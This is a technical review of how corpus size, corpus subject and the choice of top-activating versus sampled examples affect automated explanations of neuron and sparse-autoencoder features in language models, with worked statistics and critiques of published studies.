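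Even the firing rate would be very uncertain. Two independent firings in 2.1 million tokens are compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from about 0.1 to 3.4 per million. A researcher would need about 16 million tokens to have a 95% chance of at least ten firings. Pairs of features fire together even more rarely. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024), at least 96% of feature pairs from two adjacent layers fired together no more than ten times in 2 million tokens, and 86% still fired together no more than ten times in 10 million.

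Researchers often drop rare features. Tian and colleagues keep a feature only if it has 15 activating passages in 2 million tokens and at least 90% of its passages still activate it after shortening. These two filters remove 51% of the features in SAEs with 65,000 features and 79% in those with a million. On Apertus-8B, a Swiss language model, van der Ben and colleagues lose 51% of features when they require ten activating examples. Corpus size therefore affects which features get an explanation at all, and average scores from such studies mainly describe the more frequent features.

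Liu and colleagues try to find missing examples without collecting more text. They put each of 255,994 vocabulary tokens directly after the marker that opens a text and record which ones activate the feature. This takes about 512,000 token positions, roughly a ninth of the dashboard corpus. For one feature, the English word "the" dominated the 45 examples on Neuronpedia. The scan found 22 activating tokens that appeared in none of those examples, including "InThe", "inthe" and the Italian "nei", "nella" and "nel", all forms of "in the".

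An explanation based on the Italian words scored 100% in the test, because all the new prompts written to fit it activated the feature and none of those written to fall just outside it did. But the explanation leaves out the English "the" that dominates the dashboard, so its recall on ordinary text could be low. The scan also misses features that need context. One feature responded to no token on its own, but to 39 of them after the word "Despite". Across 100 features, explanations that started from dashboard examples still scored slightly higher after refinement, at 91.4% compared with 88.5%.

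### Direct tests of corpus size

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that compares explanations of the same language model features from corpora of different sizes, with everything else fixed. Van der Ben and colleagues vary the source of the text, the random draw of examples, the explainer and the wording of explanations, but keep the corpus size at 10,000 sequences throughout. Their checklist of what future papers should report does include corpus size.

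The closest test is small and uses an image classifier, ResNet-50. In *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025) labelled its neurons using 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet validation images. They used CLIP-Dissect, which chooses a label from a fixed vocabulary. One neuron got the label "signage" at two of the four sizes, and "merchandising" and "slogan" at the others. Another got "python" twice, "reptiles" once and "sculpture" once. Yan and colleagues judge that the labels describe the neurons more accurately when there are more images.

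That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is a few illustrated neurons without scores. Labels also change when the corpus size stays the same. In a separate experiment on ResNet-50, Yan and colleagues repeatedly drew samples of equal size from one image collection, with replacement. On average, CLIP-Dissect's most common label for a neuron came up in only 67% of the samples. Some of the differences between 100 and 50,000 images could therefore be due to chance.

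The same paper proves a bound on how accurately a sample can measure the fit of a label. Suppose there are C candidate labels, and we estimate each label's recall from n of the feature's firings, drawn at random. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is within

√(ln(2C/δ) / (2n))

of the true value. For 1,000 labels and 95% confidence, a margin of 0.1 takes 530 firings. The "to be" feature fires about 50 times per million tokens, so it would need a corpus of about 10.6 million tokens. A feature that fires once per million would need 530 million. With the 105 firings in the existing dashboard corpus, the margin for "to be" is 0.22. The bound covers the worst case, so the actual errors would usually be smaller. It is also less demanding for a single explanation tested on fresh passages, where 185 firings are enough for a margin of 0.1.

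Precision is estimated only from inputs that fit the label, which can be a much smaller sample than the one used for recall. In one simulation by Yan and colleagues, a neuron fired on 5% of inputs, while the concept occurred in only 0.1%. Recall was therefore estimated from 50 times as many inputs as precision, and the precision estimates were much worse.

A larger corpus always helps under the bound but can hurt in the constructed example, because the two choose examples differently. The bound applies to a random sample of firings, which keeps the same mixture of concepts as it grows and so measures that mixture more accurately. The constructed example uses a top-10 list, which stays at ten examples but is drawn from further into the tail as the corpus grows, so the list no longer measures the same thing.

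A modest experiment on a language model could separate these effects. Researchers could draw several samples of each size from one large corpus. For each sample, they would explain every feature twice, once from its top ten examples and once from ten random firings, and score all the explanations on the same held-out passages. The repeated samples would show how much the explanations vary by chance. If the constructed example is realistic for some features, the recall of their top-10 explanations should fall as the corpus grows, while the recall of their random-firing explanations should stay about the same.

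## How does the subject matter of the corpus change the explanation?

A feature's top-activating examples can also change because the new corpus covers a different subject. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found a neuron that seemed to represent the meanings of songs in one corpus and historical events in another. Papers that warn about top-activating examples still cite this result.

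The model was BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT puts a marker in front of every input, and the final layer's output at that marker is a common summary of the whole sentence. It consists of 768 numbers, and Bolukbasi and colleagues treat each one as a neuron. They recorded these numbers for 624,712 sentences from four corpora, whose top-activating sentences turned out to have very different themes:

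| Corpus | Content | Sentences | Some patterns among top sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quora Question Pairs | Questions from the website Quora | 164,246 | Mathematics, programming, relationship advice |
| QNLI | Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset | 58,645 | Military conflict, population statistics |
| Wikipedia | Random sample of the encyclopedia | 203,736 | School districts, television shows, Olympic facts |
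| Toronto BookCorpus | Online novels | 198,085 | Flirtation, quoted speech, medieval Europe |

On Quora, the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly included questions about what songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears mean. On QNLI, they included sentences that began with a date and reported an event, such as an air battle in September 1940 or a record contract in August 2010. In the novels, they described characters taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket and a coat. Each list alone would support a confident explanation, but none of the three explanations fits the other two lists.

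### The annotation experiment

Six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences to find out whether neuron 221 was unusual. Each set held the top ten sentences for a neuron, the top ten for a random direction (a random weighted combination of the 768 numbers), or ten random sentences. Two annotators read each set, knowing which corpus it came from but not whether the sentences were top-activating or random. A pattern had to cover at least three of the ten sentences.

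| Type of set | Sets | Both found a pattern | Neither did | Annotators disagreed | Sentences fitting the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 12% | 8% | 6.80 |
| Top ten for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 0% | 18% | 6.89 |
| Ten random sentences | 29 | 14% | 48% | 38% | 5.05 |

The top-activating sentences nearly always seemed to share a meaningful pattern, even for random directions, which there is no particular reason to expect BERT to use. Usually, about three of the ten sentences did not fit the pattern.

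Bolukbasi and colleagues counted an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora. This average is based on little data. They report 25 neurons, but their counts for the separate corpora add up to 25, so these are probably 25 lists, each for one neuron in one corpus. Eight of the lists come from QNLI. If those eight are all for different neurons, the 25 lists cover at least eight neurons, an average of at most about three lists per neuron.

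At that rate, a neuron's apparent meaning would change with almost every new corpus. But a single list can contain several patterns, and the experiment didn't compare samples from the same corpus. If two halves of the Quora questions would also have produced different patterns for the same neuron, the 2.5 partly reflects ordinary variation between samples.

### Why the lists differ and still look coherent

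The simplest reason the explanation changes is that the corpora have little in common. On a two-dimensional map of the sentence vectors, each corpus forms its own cluster, and a linear classifier could predict with high accuracy which corpus a vector came from. The sentences furthest along a given direction are therefore in a different part of the space for each corpus.

The lists also often differ in activation strength. In 62% of cases across all neurons and pairs of corpora, every sentence on one top-ten list had a higher activation than every sentence on the other. In these cases, merging the two corpora would give a top ten drawn entirely from one of them.

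This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. According to Bolukbasi and colleagues, they exist because BERT places similar sentences close together, so any small region of the space tends to have a common theme.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 clusters of 164 sentences each, which is about the size of the Quora corpus. Along some direction, the cluster centres are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the sentences in each cluster vary around its centre with a standard deviation of 0.1. The highest centre is then typically about 0.3 above the next highest, or three times the standard deviation within a cluster. For most directions, the ten strongest sentences would therefore all come from one cluster and share a subject, even if the direction has nothing to do with that subject.

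To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how similar the sentences on a list are to each other, using the dot products of their vectors. They compared these values with the dot products between each sentence and its ten nearest neighbours in the corpus. If a list is just a neighbourhood, the two sets of values should have similar histograms h₁ and h₂. The locality score is the overlap between the histograms:

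L = Σ min(h₁, h₂) / Σ max(h₁, h₂), summed over the bars.

On a scale from 0 to 1, lists with a pattern averaged 0.026 and lists without one averaged 0.010, a difference that would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0004). Lists with a pattern averaged higher in each corpus, but the difference was not statistically significant at the 5% level in QNLI or Wikipedia.

Bolukbasi and colleagues conclude that the patterns come mainly from local similarity, but these scores can't show that. Both averages are close to zero, so the test provides little information about how much of a pattern local similarity explains. A high score is also compatible with a concept that the neuron tracks everywhere. Bolukbasi and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that such a concept can't explain a neuron whose apparent meaning changes between corpora.

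Some unusual sentences appear on many lists. The 768 top-ten lists for the Quora corpus have 7,680 places, but only 4,551 different sentences fill them. A question about a Snoop Dogg lyric is on 56 lists. The 1% of sentences furthest from the others account for 48% of the places. Several neurons respond most strongly to sentences with nested quotation marks. The song questions for neuron 221 also have these marks, so the neuron's Quora pattern may have as much to do with punctuation as with music. However, the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the most distant 1% or 10% of sentences.

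The annotators are another cause. One recorded 40 patterns in 25 sets, while another recorded 23 in 40 sets. People also disagreed about 38% of the random sets, so some of the patterns probably reflect a reader's willingness to see one.

### Concepts that hold across corpora

An explanation from one corpus is safe to use elsewhere only if the concept also correlates with the feature's activation in other text. Bolukbasi and colleagues call a concept global if it becomes more common as activation rises, whichever corpus the sentences come from, and dataset-level if this happens only within one corpus. A local concept is only a cluster; sentences about mathematics, for instance, may lie close together without any direction along which mathematics becomes steadily more common.

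They looked for global concepts using individual tokens as a stand-in. For each neuron, they sorted a corpus by activation, cut it into fifths, and counted how often a token appeared in each fifth. They did this for the 915 tokens that appear at least 100 times in every corpus. A token has a monotonic trend if its count rises at every step or falls at every step. Five different counts in random order would show such a trend with probability 2/5!, or 1.7%.

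| Number of corpora | Neuron and token pairs with a monotonic trend in all of them |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| Four | 1.9% |

The 1.7% expected by chance applies to a single corpus, so it is the wrong baseline for the 1.9% in the last row. If trends in the four corpora were unrelated, about 0.06% of pairs would rise in all four or fall in all four, given the observed rates in each corpus. The actual figure is about 1.6%, some 25 times as many, so BERT does have global directions.

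Fewer than one in ten of the trends that a researcher would find in one corpus also appear in the other three. Between the novels and QNLI, 7.4% of pairs have a trend in both corpora, but only 5.9% have the same trend, so about a fifth of the shared trends run in opposite directions.

The tokens with the most consistent trends are the quotation mark, "can", "is", "are" and "was". A reader who sees ten questions about songs is unlikely to pick out any of these as the neuron's meaning. A top-ten list can also hide a global concept because most sentences involve several concepts, and the most noticeable one they share may be irrelevant. If a direction combines ten global concepts, the list may contain one sentence for each and show no pattern.

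### Does the problem extend to other models?

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied one model and mainly its last layer. They looked informally at layers 2 and 7 and believe the illusion occurs there too, but leave a full analysis to others. Their vectors summarise whole sentences, whereas most current work explains activations at individual tokens. A BERT neuron in these vectors has a non-zero value on practically every sentence, so every corpus produces a top-ten list for it, even if the corpus contains nothing relevant.

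SAE features are zero on most inputs, which should make their explanations depend less on the corpus. A feature for song titles could be zero throughout a corpus of legal documents, while a BERT neuron's activations would still rank them. But where an SAE feature does fire, its activation is a weighted sum of the model's state plus a constant, so its top-activating examples are still the inputs furthest along one direction, as in BERT. If similar passages have similar states, these examples may again come from one cluster in the corpus. SAE training may make this less common, but experiments are needed to show by how much.

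*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a review of the field, still lists dataset bias as a source of misleading explanations, even when the examples are real text. It attributes many of the difficulties with top-activating examples to the fact that they show only what accompanies a high activation, which may not be what causes it.

Some features may depend less on the subject matter of the corpus. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, study "next-token neurons" in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of language models. The output weights of each such neuron closely match a single token, so a neuron for "go" makes the model more likely to continue with "go". They argue that such a neuron probably does the same job in any kind of text. They use 10,000 prompts from the Pile, which mixes code, books, academic writing and other sources. In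 the 50 cases they tabulate, the top prompts came from two to nine of these sources, most often four.

Neo and colleagues argue for this but did not test it by comparing explanations from separate corpora. They concede that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reaches its highest activations only in one kind of text. Their examples suggest a further difficulty. The neuron for "number" receives input from one component of the model in phrases like "debuted at number one", and from another in phrases like "passport number". A corpus of music journalism would mostly contain the first use, and a corpus of application forms the second. Descriptions of when the neuron fires would therefore differ between the two corpora, even though it would promote the same token in both.

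### SAE features on several corpora

Paulo and colleagues ran their pipeline on the Pile and RedPajama-v2 for the same 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B. The median detection score was 0.76 on the Pile and 0.74 on RedPajama, compared with 0.51 for random explanations. The middle half of the scores fell between 0.67 and 0.85 on the Pile and between 0.63 and 0.85 on RedPajama. The researchers conclude that active features are about equally interpretable on either corpus.

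That result leaves open whether a feature got the same explanation from both corpora. Each explanation seems to have been scored on passages from the corpus that produced it. If so, "questions about song meanings" could score well on Quora and "events with dates" could score well on Wikipedia, for the same neuron. We would therefore expect similar scores with or without the illusion. The two corpora are also both broad collections of text, so switching between them is a much milder change than going from Quora to novels. And the many features in this SAE that hardly fire on RedPajama cannot lower the RedPajama median.

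Van der Ben and colleagues come closer, because they compared the explanations themselves. They explained the same SAE features separately from the Pile, from C4 (cleaned web text), from Wikipedia and from code on GitHub, using the ten strongest passages in each. An embedding model then turned every explanation into a vector. The similarity of two explanations is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. For comparison, van der Ben and colleagues also kept the corpus fixed and changed other parts of the pipeline, in the small model Pythia-160M and in Apertus-8B:

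| What changed | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.942 | 0.949 |
| Random draw of ten examples from the top 100 | 0.892 | 0.878 |
| Explainer | 0.853 | 0.841 |
| Corpus | 0.840 | 0.824 |

Changing the corpus altered the explanations most, though only slightly more than changing the explainer. Van der Ben and colleagues describe the similarities as high throughout, but this is hard to judge because they report no figure for explanations of unrelated features. Embedding models often rate even unrelated short texts as fairly similar. If unrelated explanations scored 0.80 on average, then for Pythia, changing the corpus would take an explanation 72% of the way from a paraphrase to an unrelated text. If they scored 0.50, the figure would be 23%. The averages also combine all pairs of corpora, so they don't show whether explanations from the Pile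 and C4 are more alike than those from Wikipedia and code.

Many features can't be compared this way. Of the 258 Pythia features that were active on at least one of the four corpora, 190 were active on all four. For Apertus, the figures were 264 and 189. More than a quarter of these features therefore had no examples in at least one corpus, though some may just be rare, since the samples had only 320,000 tokens. All 258 Pythia features were active on the Pile, which was also the SAE's training data.

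Nobody seems to have published a similar comparison between web text and chat transcripts. It would matter in practice because many people use language models through chat, while examples usually come from collections such as the Pile. A useful version would score every explanation on both kinds of text. If a feature's explanation from web text predicts its activations on web text but not on chat, the explanation is specific to the corpus, even if the explanation from chat is worded similarly. The drop in score would have to exceed the variation between two samples of the same kind of text, because van der Ben and colleagues found that scores are unstable even between similar corpora.

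### Using several corpora

As a remedy, Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis on several datasets. A researcher would make a separate top-k list for each corpus and check whether one explanation fits them all. Paulo and colleagues estimate that explaining a million features with their setup costs $200, so doing this for four corpora would cost only about $800. Scoring the explanations would cost considerably more.

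When the lists differ, the feature may be polysemantic, and the right explanation then includes the concept from each list. Or the concepts may only reflect local clusters, and none of them belongs in the explanation. For neuron 221, "song meanings, dated events and taking objects out of pockets" could correctly describe three separate functions or just list three coincidental clusters. The test with fifths can help distinguish these cases. If song questions become steadily more common among Quora sentences as the activation rises, the neuron has at least a dataset-level connection with them. If they appear only at the very top, they may just be the cluster that happens to lie furthest out.

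A mixed corpus such as the Pile is more convenient because it needs only one list, but a single source can dominate that list, as the rare concept B did in the constructed example about corpus size. If 1% of a million passages are legal documents, and their activations have the same normal spread as the rest but a mean two standard deviations higher, they will fill about 9.8 of the top ten places on average. In 62% of the BERT comparisons, the two lists had no overlap in activation, which suggests that one source often dominates, at least for that model.

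Showing the source next to each example warns the reader when a list comes from only one kind of text. Taking a fixed number of examples from each source goes further, because every source then appears on the list. The weaker examples would need their activations beside them, so that the reader can see whether a source really activates the feature or even its top examples are weak. For SAE features, a source on which the feature never fires should be listed with no examples, which is useful information if the sample is large enough.

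*Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) varies the examples instead of the corpus. It starts with a neuron's top 20 examples and cuts each one down to the shortest passage that keeps at least half of the activation. It then replaces the important words with likely alternatives from another language model and keeps the new passages that still produce more than half of the shortened passage's activation. For one neuron that fires on "except", this helps to show which preceding words matter. The method can separate the cause of an activation from the subject of the passage, which a plain list of top examples cannot do. But it explores only close variations of the examples it already has, so replacing single words in a question about a Johnny Cash song is unlikely to produce a passage about the Battle of Britain.

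### Reading the weights instead

A feature's weights are the same whatever text the model reads, so a description based on them would avoid the choice of corpus. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, give this as a reason for their method, ROTATE. It multiplies a neuron's weight vector w by U, the matrix the model uses to turn its internal state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The result, z = wU, shows which tokens the weights are most closely connected with.

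If a neuron represents one clear concept, a few related tokens usually have much larger values in z than all the others. Kurtosis measures this. It is the average of ((z − mean of z) / standard deviation of z)⁴, which equals 3 for a Gaussian and is higher when a few values are extreme. A polysemantic neuron tends to have lower kurtosis because its weights mix several concepts. ROTATE therefore looks for a vector v that is close to w but has higher kurtosis, by minimising

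−λ log(1 + kurtosis of vU) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The first term rewards high kurtosis and the rest penalises moving away from w, and λ sets the balance between them. Avrahamy and colleagues call the resulting vector a vocabulary channel. After finding one, the program blocks the tokens that stood out and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. A neuron for two unrelated concepts should get a separate channel for each, even if the corpus contains only one of them.

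Removing a channel from the weights gives causal evidence of whether it matters, which a list of examples cannot provide. Removing the channel that best matched an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input to nearly zero, while removing other channels left it almost unchanged.

The search for channels uses no text, but the step that describes them does. A language model describes each channel from its 50 strongest tokens and its top-activating examples in 2 million tokens of the Pile. A biased corpus can therefore still mislead the model, though the model can now check the examples against the 50 tokens.

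Avrahamy and colleagues compared ROTATE's descriptions of 150 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with two sets based on top-activating examples. A language model judged which description better explained a passage that activates the neuron. One of the two sets used the top 20 examples from the Pile plus the tokens connected with the unmodified weights. It nearly tied with ROTATE on the Pile passages that activated the neurons most strongly, but ROTATE had a clearer lead on the strongest passages from FineWeb, a different web corpus. We would expect this if descriptions based on Pile examples partly reflect the Pile.

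However, the comparison favours broad descriptions, because the judge saw only passages that activate the neuron, so it tested recall but not precision. Each ROTATE description summarises dozens of channels, which may make it broader than the descriptions it was compared with. The method also depends on a close relation between weights and vocabulary. Its advantage over SAE-based descriptions was smaller in layer 4 of Gemma-2-2B than in layer 18 of Llama, and Avrahamy and colleagues suggest that concepts in early layers are harder to separate.

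*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) applies a similar idea to SAE features. It generates a description from the feature's decoder direction, the vector that the feature adds when the SAE rebuilds the model's state. For one feature, Neuronpedia's explanation is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while the new method gives "forever". The shorter description is more accurate, because "forever" is the strongest token in every context. But the text examples already showed this, so the error probably came from the explainer rather than the corpus. The paper presents such cases as selected examples and proposes its descriptions as a complement to those from text. Deciding which of two descriptions was right required looking at the top-activating examples.

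## What changes when examples come from the whole activation range?

A top-activating list leaves out most of a feature's firings, and researchers have looked at some of the rest since the early work on SAEs. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) split the activations of a one-layer language model into thousands of features. For every feature, they published the top examples, followed by samples from lower intervals spaced evenly by activation value. They also rated features and neurons by hand on a rubric. They subjectively judged features scoring above 8 to be quite interpretable, while the median neuron scored 0.

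"Towards Monosemanticity" describes a feature that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fires. Arabic's share of those tokens rises with activation, from 25% where the feature is barely active to 98% above an activation of 5. "Arabic script" is an excellent explanation of the strong firings but covers only a quarter of the weakest ones. That quarter is still about 190 times Arabic's share of the training tokens, so the weakest firings are far from random.

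A reader can't discover any of this from top examples alone. Adding weaker examples may reveal it, depending on how the researcher picks them.

### Five ways to choose examples

Suppose a feature fires n times in the corpus and the explainer's prompt has room for 40 examples. Researchers could fill it in at least five ways:

- Top-k selection takes the 40 strongest firings.
- Uniform sampling draws 40 firings at random, so each has the same chance, 40/n, of appearing.
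- Rank-quantile sampling sorts the firings by activation and cuts the sorted list into groups of equal size, such as ten groups of n/10 (deciles). It then draws four firings from each.
- Value-interval sampling cuts the range from zero to the maximum activation into ten intervals of equal width and draws four firings from each, however many the interval contains.
- Pool sampling collects a large fixed number of the strongest inputs, such as 1,000, and draws 40 of those at random.

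Rank quantiles and value intervals are easy to confuse. Paulo and colleagues sample from deciles and say they are following Bricken and colleagues, who instead use intervals of equal width.

When activations are skewed, dividing them into ten intervals of equal width gives very different groups from dividing them into deciles by rank. Suppose a feature fires 10,000 times and its activations follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. The strongest activation is then typically about 9.2, so each interval is 0.92 wide. The lowest interval contains about 6,000 firings and the highest only two or three. Each rank decile contains 1,000 firings, but the weakest decile runs from 0 to 0.11 and the strongest from 2.3 to 9.2, which is three-quarters of the whole range.

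| Scheme | Examples from the weakest half of firings | From the strongest tenth | From the strongest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Uniform | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Rank deciles | 20 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Value intervals | 3 | 27 | 17 |
| Pool of 1,000 | 0 | 40 | 4 |

These are averages. Value intervals supply only about 37 examples in total, because the top two intervals contain about six firings between them.

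Uniform sampling and rank deciles give the same mixture of examples on average. Deciles only reduce the random variation, since 40 uniform draws have a 1.5% chance of including nothing from the strongest tenth. Sampling from value intervals gives a mixture much closer to a top-activating list, with a few weak examples added.

Only uniform and rank-quantile samples keep the same composition as the corpus grows. Value intervals change because their boundaries depend on the single strongest activation. With ten times as much text, the typical maximum in this example rises from 9.2 to 11.5, which makes every interval a quarter wider. If one outlier is twice as strong as anything else, the upper half of the intervals will contain only that outlier.

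Puri and colleagues also give outliers as the reason for their pool of 1,000 sentences. Their corpus has 88.7 million sentences, so the pool is the top 0.001%. If the "to be" feature fired at the rate shown on Neuronpedia, it would fire about 114,000 times in this corpus, and the pool would cover less than 1% of those firings. For a feature that activates on only 800 sentences, the pool would include all of them.

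Puri and colleagues did not compare the pool with other sampling schemes, and they suggest that more complex sampling might do better. For an SAE with 16,000 features, their descriptions had higher average purity than Neuronpedia's (0.69 versus 0.60). But the two sets of descriptions also differ in their prompts and text preparation, so the pool may explain little of the difference in purity.

### The effect on scores

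Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing examples directly. They explained over 500 features of their 131,000-feature SAE on Gemma 2 9B, using 40 examples per feature that were sampled uniformly, drawn from rank quantiles, or taken from the top. They tested each explanation on 100 activating passages, ten from each decile, and 100 non-activating ones, using fuzzing, detection and an embedding score. For the embedding score, a small model turns the explanation and the passages into vectors, and the score is the chance that an activating passage is closer to the explanation than a non-activating one.

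| Source of the 40 examples | Fuzzing, median | Detection, median | Embedding, median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Rank quantiles | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.68 |
| Top | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| (Random explanation) | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Sampling from the whole range improved fuzzing scores a little and detection scores even less. The middle half of the fuzzing scores for quantile examples runs from 0.69 to 0.87, so scores vary far more between features than between sampling schemes. With 500 features and this much spread, a gap of 0.04 between two medians is nearly four times its standard error, and a gap of 0.02 is about twice its standard error. The fuzzing improvement is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the detection improvement could be. Comparing the schemes feature by feature would be more sensitive, since all three were used to explain the same features.

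In the same study, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 40 raised both medians by 0.03. Switching from top examples to quantiles therefore helps fuzzing about as much as quadrupling the number of examples, without adding tokens. Puri and colleagues also found modest gains from more examples. For SAE features, going from 5 to 50 examples raised average purity from 0.67 to 0.71.

The overall difference was small, but it combined a gain and a loss. Explanations from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating passages but missed more of the activating ones, especially in the weaker deciles. All explanations became less accurate as activations weakened, and those from top examples did so faster. A test that used only strongly activating passages would not have shown this. The choice of test passages also favours quantile sampling, because the test gives each decile the same weight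 as the quantile-sampled prompt does.

The embedding score reversed the order, ranking explanations written from top examples first. Paulo and colleagues don't explain why. One possibility is that a short explanation with a single subject makes a better search query, while a sentence that lists several alternatives has a vector somewhere between the vectors for each alternative. The embedding score also agrees only weakly with fuzzing, with a rank correlation of 0.41 across 800 explanations.

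### When each kind of example misleads

Paulo and colleagues describe two features for which the choice of examples mattered far more than the medians suggest. Given the top examples of one feature, the explainer wrote that it represents the concept of a buffer, something that separates or protects one thing from another. Given examples from across the range, it wrote that the feature responds to words for separation, such as buffers, zones and cushions, and also to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy", the name of a television character. The second explanation scored 0.95 on fuzzing and 0.93 on detection, compared with 0.80 and 0.74 for the first. The feature may respond partly to spelling, and nobody could tell that from a list that contains only the word "buffer".

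For the other feature, the top examples worked better. The explainer described them as being about food, often leftovers, and about eating, serving or storing it. From random examples, it produced an explanation about tokens near "prepositions, articles, and words that signal possession or quantity", which would fit almost any English sentence. The food explanation scored 0.89 on both fuzzing and detection, while the one from random examples scored 0.57 and 0.54, barely above chance.

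Most of the passages in the weaker half of the feature's activation range fit the food explanation, although the explainer failed to notice the pattern when it saw a random selection. A detection score of 0.89 on 200 passages means 22 errors. Even if every error was an activating passage that the scorer rejected, the scorer accepted 78 of the 100 activating passages, and at least 28 of those must come from the 50 in the weaker half.

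So the two failures need different remedies. No explainer could have learned about "Buffy" from top examples that didn't mention her, but a better one might have noticed the food in the random examples. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones. But a stronger explainer may not help much on average. In their tests, explanations by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and by a person had about the same median fuzzing and detection scores as Llama's.

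Telling the explainer how strong each example is could let it rely on the strong examples and use the weak ones as a check, but the gain was small. Adding activation values to the prompt raised the median fuzzing and detection scores by 0.01 each. Puri and colleagues found that average purity for SAE features was 0.72 with numbers, compared with 0.69 with simple marks around the activating words.

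### A rare concept in the whole range

Neither of those features responds to a concept that is both rare and strongly activating, like concept B in the constructed example about corpus size. At 10 million tokens, B accounts for one firing in a thousand but nine of the top ten examples, so A hardly appears in the list.

Uniform sampling has the opposite fault, because it usually misses the Bs. The chance that 40 draws include at least one B is 1 − 0.999^40, or 3.9%. Splitting the draws equally across rank deciles hardly changes this. Practically all the Bs are in the strongest decile, where they make up 1% of the firings, so four draws from that decile include a B with probability 1 − 0.99^4, which is also 3.9%. A researcher would need about 3,000 uniform draws for a 95% chance of seeing one. Without a B in the sample, the explanation would be "A", which is right for 99.9% of firings but wrong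 for nearly all the strongest ones.

Sampling by value interval works best in this example. With 10 million tokens, the strongest activation is about 9.5, and the top three of ten intervals contain most of the Bs and hardly any As. Taking four examples from each interval would typically give about 29 As and eight Bs. A sample from a corpus ten times as large would still include both concepts.

However, B now makes up a fifth of the examples but only a thousandth of the firings, and the reader can't tell this from the examples. Anthropic's feature pages also use evenly spaced intervals, and *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* proposes printing the share of firings next to each one, for example "0.4% of activations".

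A pool of 1,000 has the same weakness as a top-activating list. With a corpus of 10 million tokens, the pool contains ten Bs and 990 As, so 40 draws from it have a 33% chance of including a B. With the 2.28 billion tokens that Puri and colleagues use, the corpus would contain about 2,300 Bs, enough to fill the pool. A prompt with 20 top examples and 20 uniform draws would show both concepts at either corpus size, and the reader could tell from its two halves which one is typical.

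All of these methods depend on B activating the feature more strongly than A does. If it didn't, B would be equally rare in every interval, and no method that selects examples by activation alone would find it reliably.

### Are weak activations noise?

Researchers disagree about whether an explanation has to cover weak firings. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, share the common view that low activations are noisier and less important than high ones. The main argument for this view, from Bricken and colleagues, is that larger activations have larger effects on the model's predictions. In their one-layer model, a feature's effect on the output scores is proportional to its activation, apart from a rescaling step. They acknowledge that there are only heuristic arguments for deeper models.

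*Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* argues against naming a feature after its strongest examples, which it compares to calling water "the drowning liquid". Its example is the Claude 3 Sonnet feature that Anthropic named after the Golden Gate Bridge. It estimates by eye from Anthropic's own graph that the bridge is relevant to fewer than 10% of the feature's firings, and perhaps only 1%.

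According to the same commentary, this matters for monitoring a model but not for steering it. To steer a model, researchers can set a feature to several times its maximum activation, where its meaning is clear. To monitor a model for code errors, they might want an alarm whenever a "code error" feature fires. If most of its firings have nothing to do with code errors, most alarms will be false. A higher threshold would remove many of these but also miss some real errors.

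Weak activations could also matter inside the model, because later layers receive the sum of all the features active at a token, including the weak ones. If a later feature adds up several earlier ones, a researcher who understands each earlier feature only at high activation can't explain what the later feature does when the earlier ones are all weakly active.

A single weak firing contributes little, but this is less clearly true of all weak firings together. In the exponential example, the weakest half of firings accounts for 15% of the feature's total activation, the strongest tenth for 33%, and the top 40 examples for 2.6%. With squared activation, which is closer to the reconstruction error that SAE training penalises, the weakest half accounts for only 3% and the strongest tenth for 60%. On either measure, the middle of the range matters, and a top-activating list omits it along with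 the weakest firings.

These shares come from a formula, and real features may be more or less skewed. Bricken and colleagues made the corresponding plot for the Arabic feature, weighting each firing by its activation, and found that most of the total activation comes from Arabic text. They also deleted the feature and found that it had helped the model predict Arabic both at strong activations and at about half that strength, and had helped more where it was more active. A direct test of the weakest firings would set only those to zero, across many features, and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

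### Evidence from intruder tests

If weak activations were only noise, the passages that produce them would have no common pattern. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested this without anyone having to describe the feature. For each feature, they took four passages from the same decile of its activations and added an intruder, a passage on which the feature doesn't fire. Someone then has to find the intruder among the five passages. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

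Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 56 features of SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They found the intruder 65% of the time overall and 78% in the highest deciles. They scored over 80% on a third of the features and under 30% on one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs across the features.

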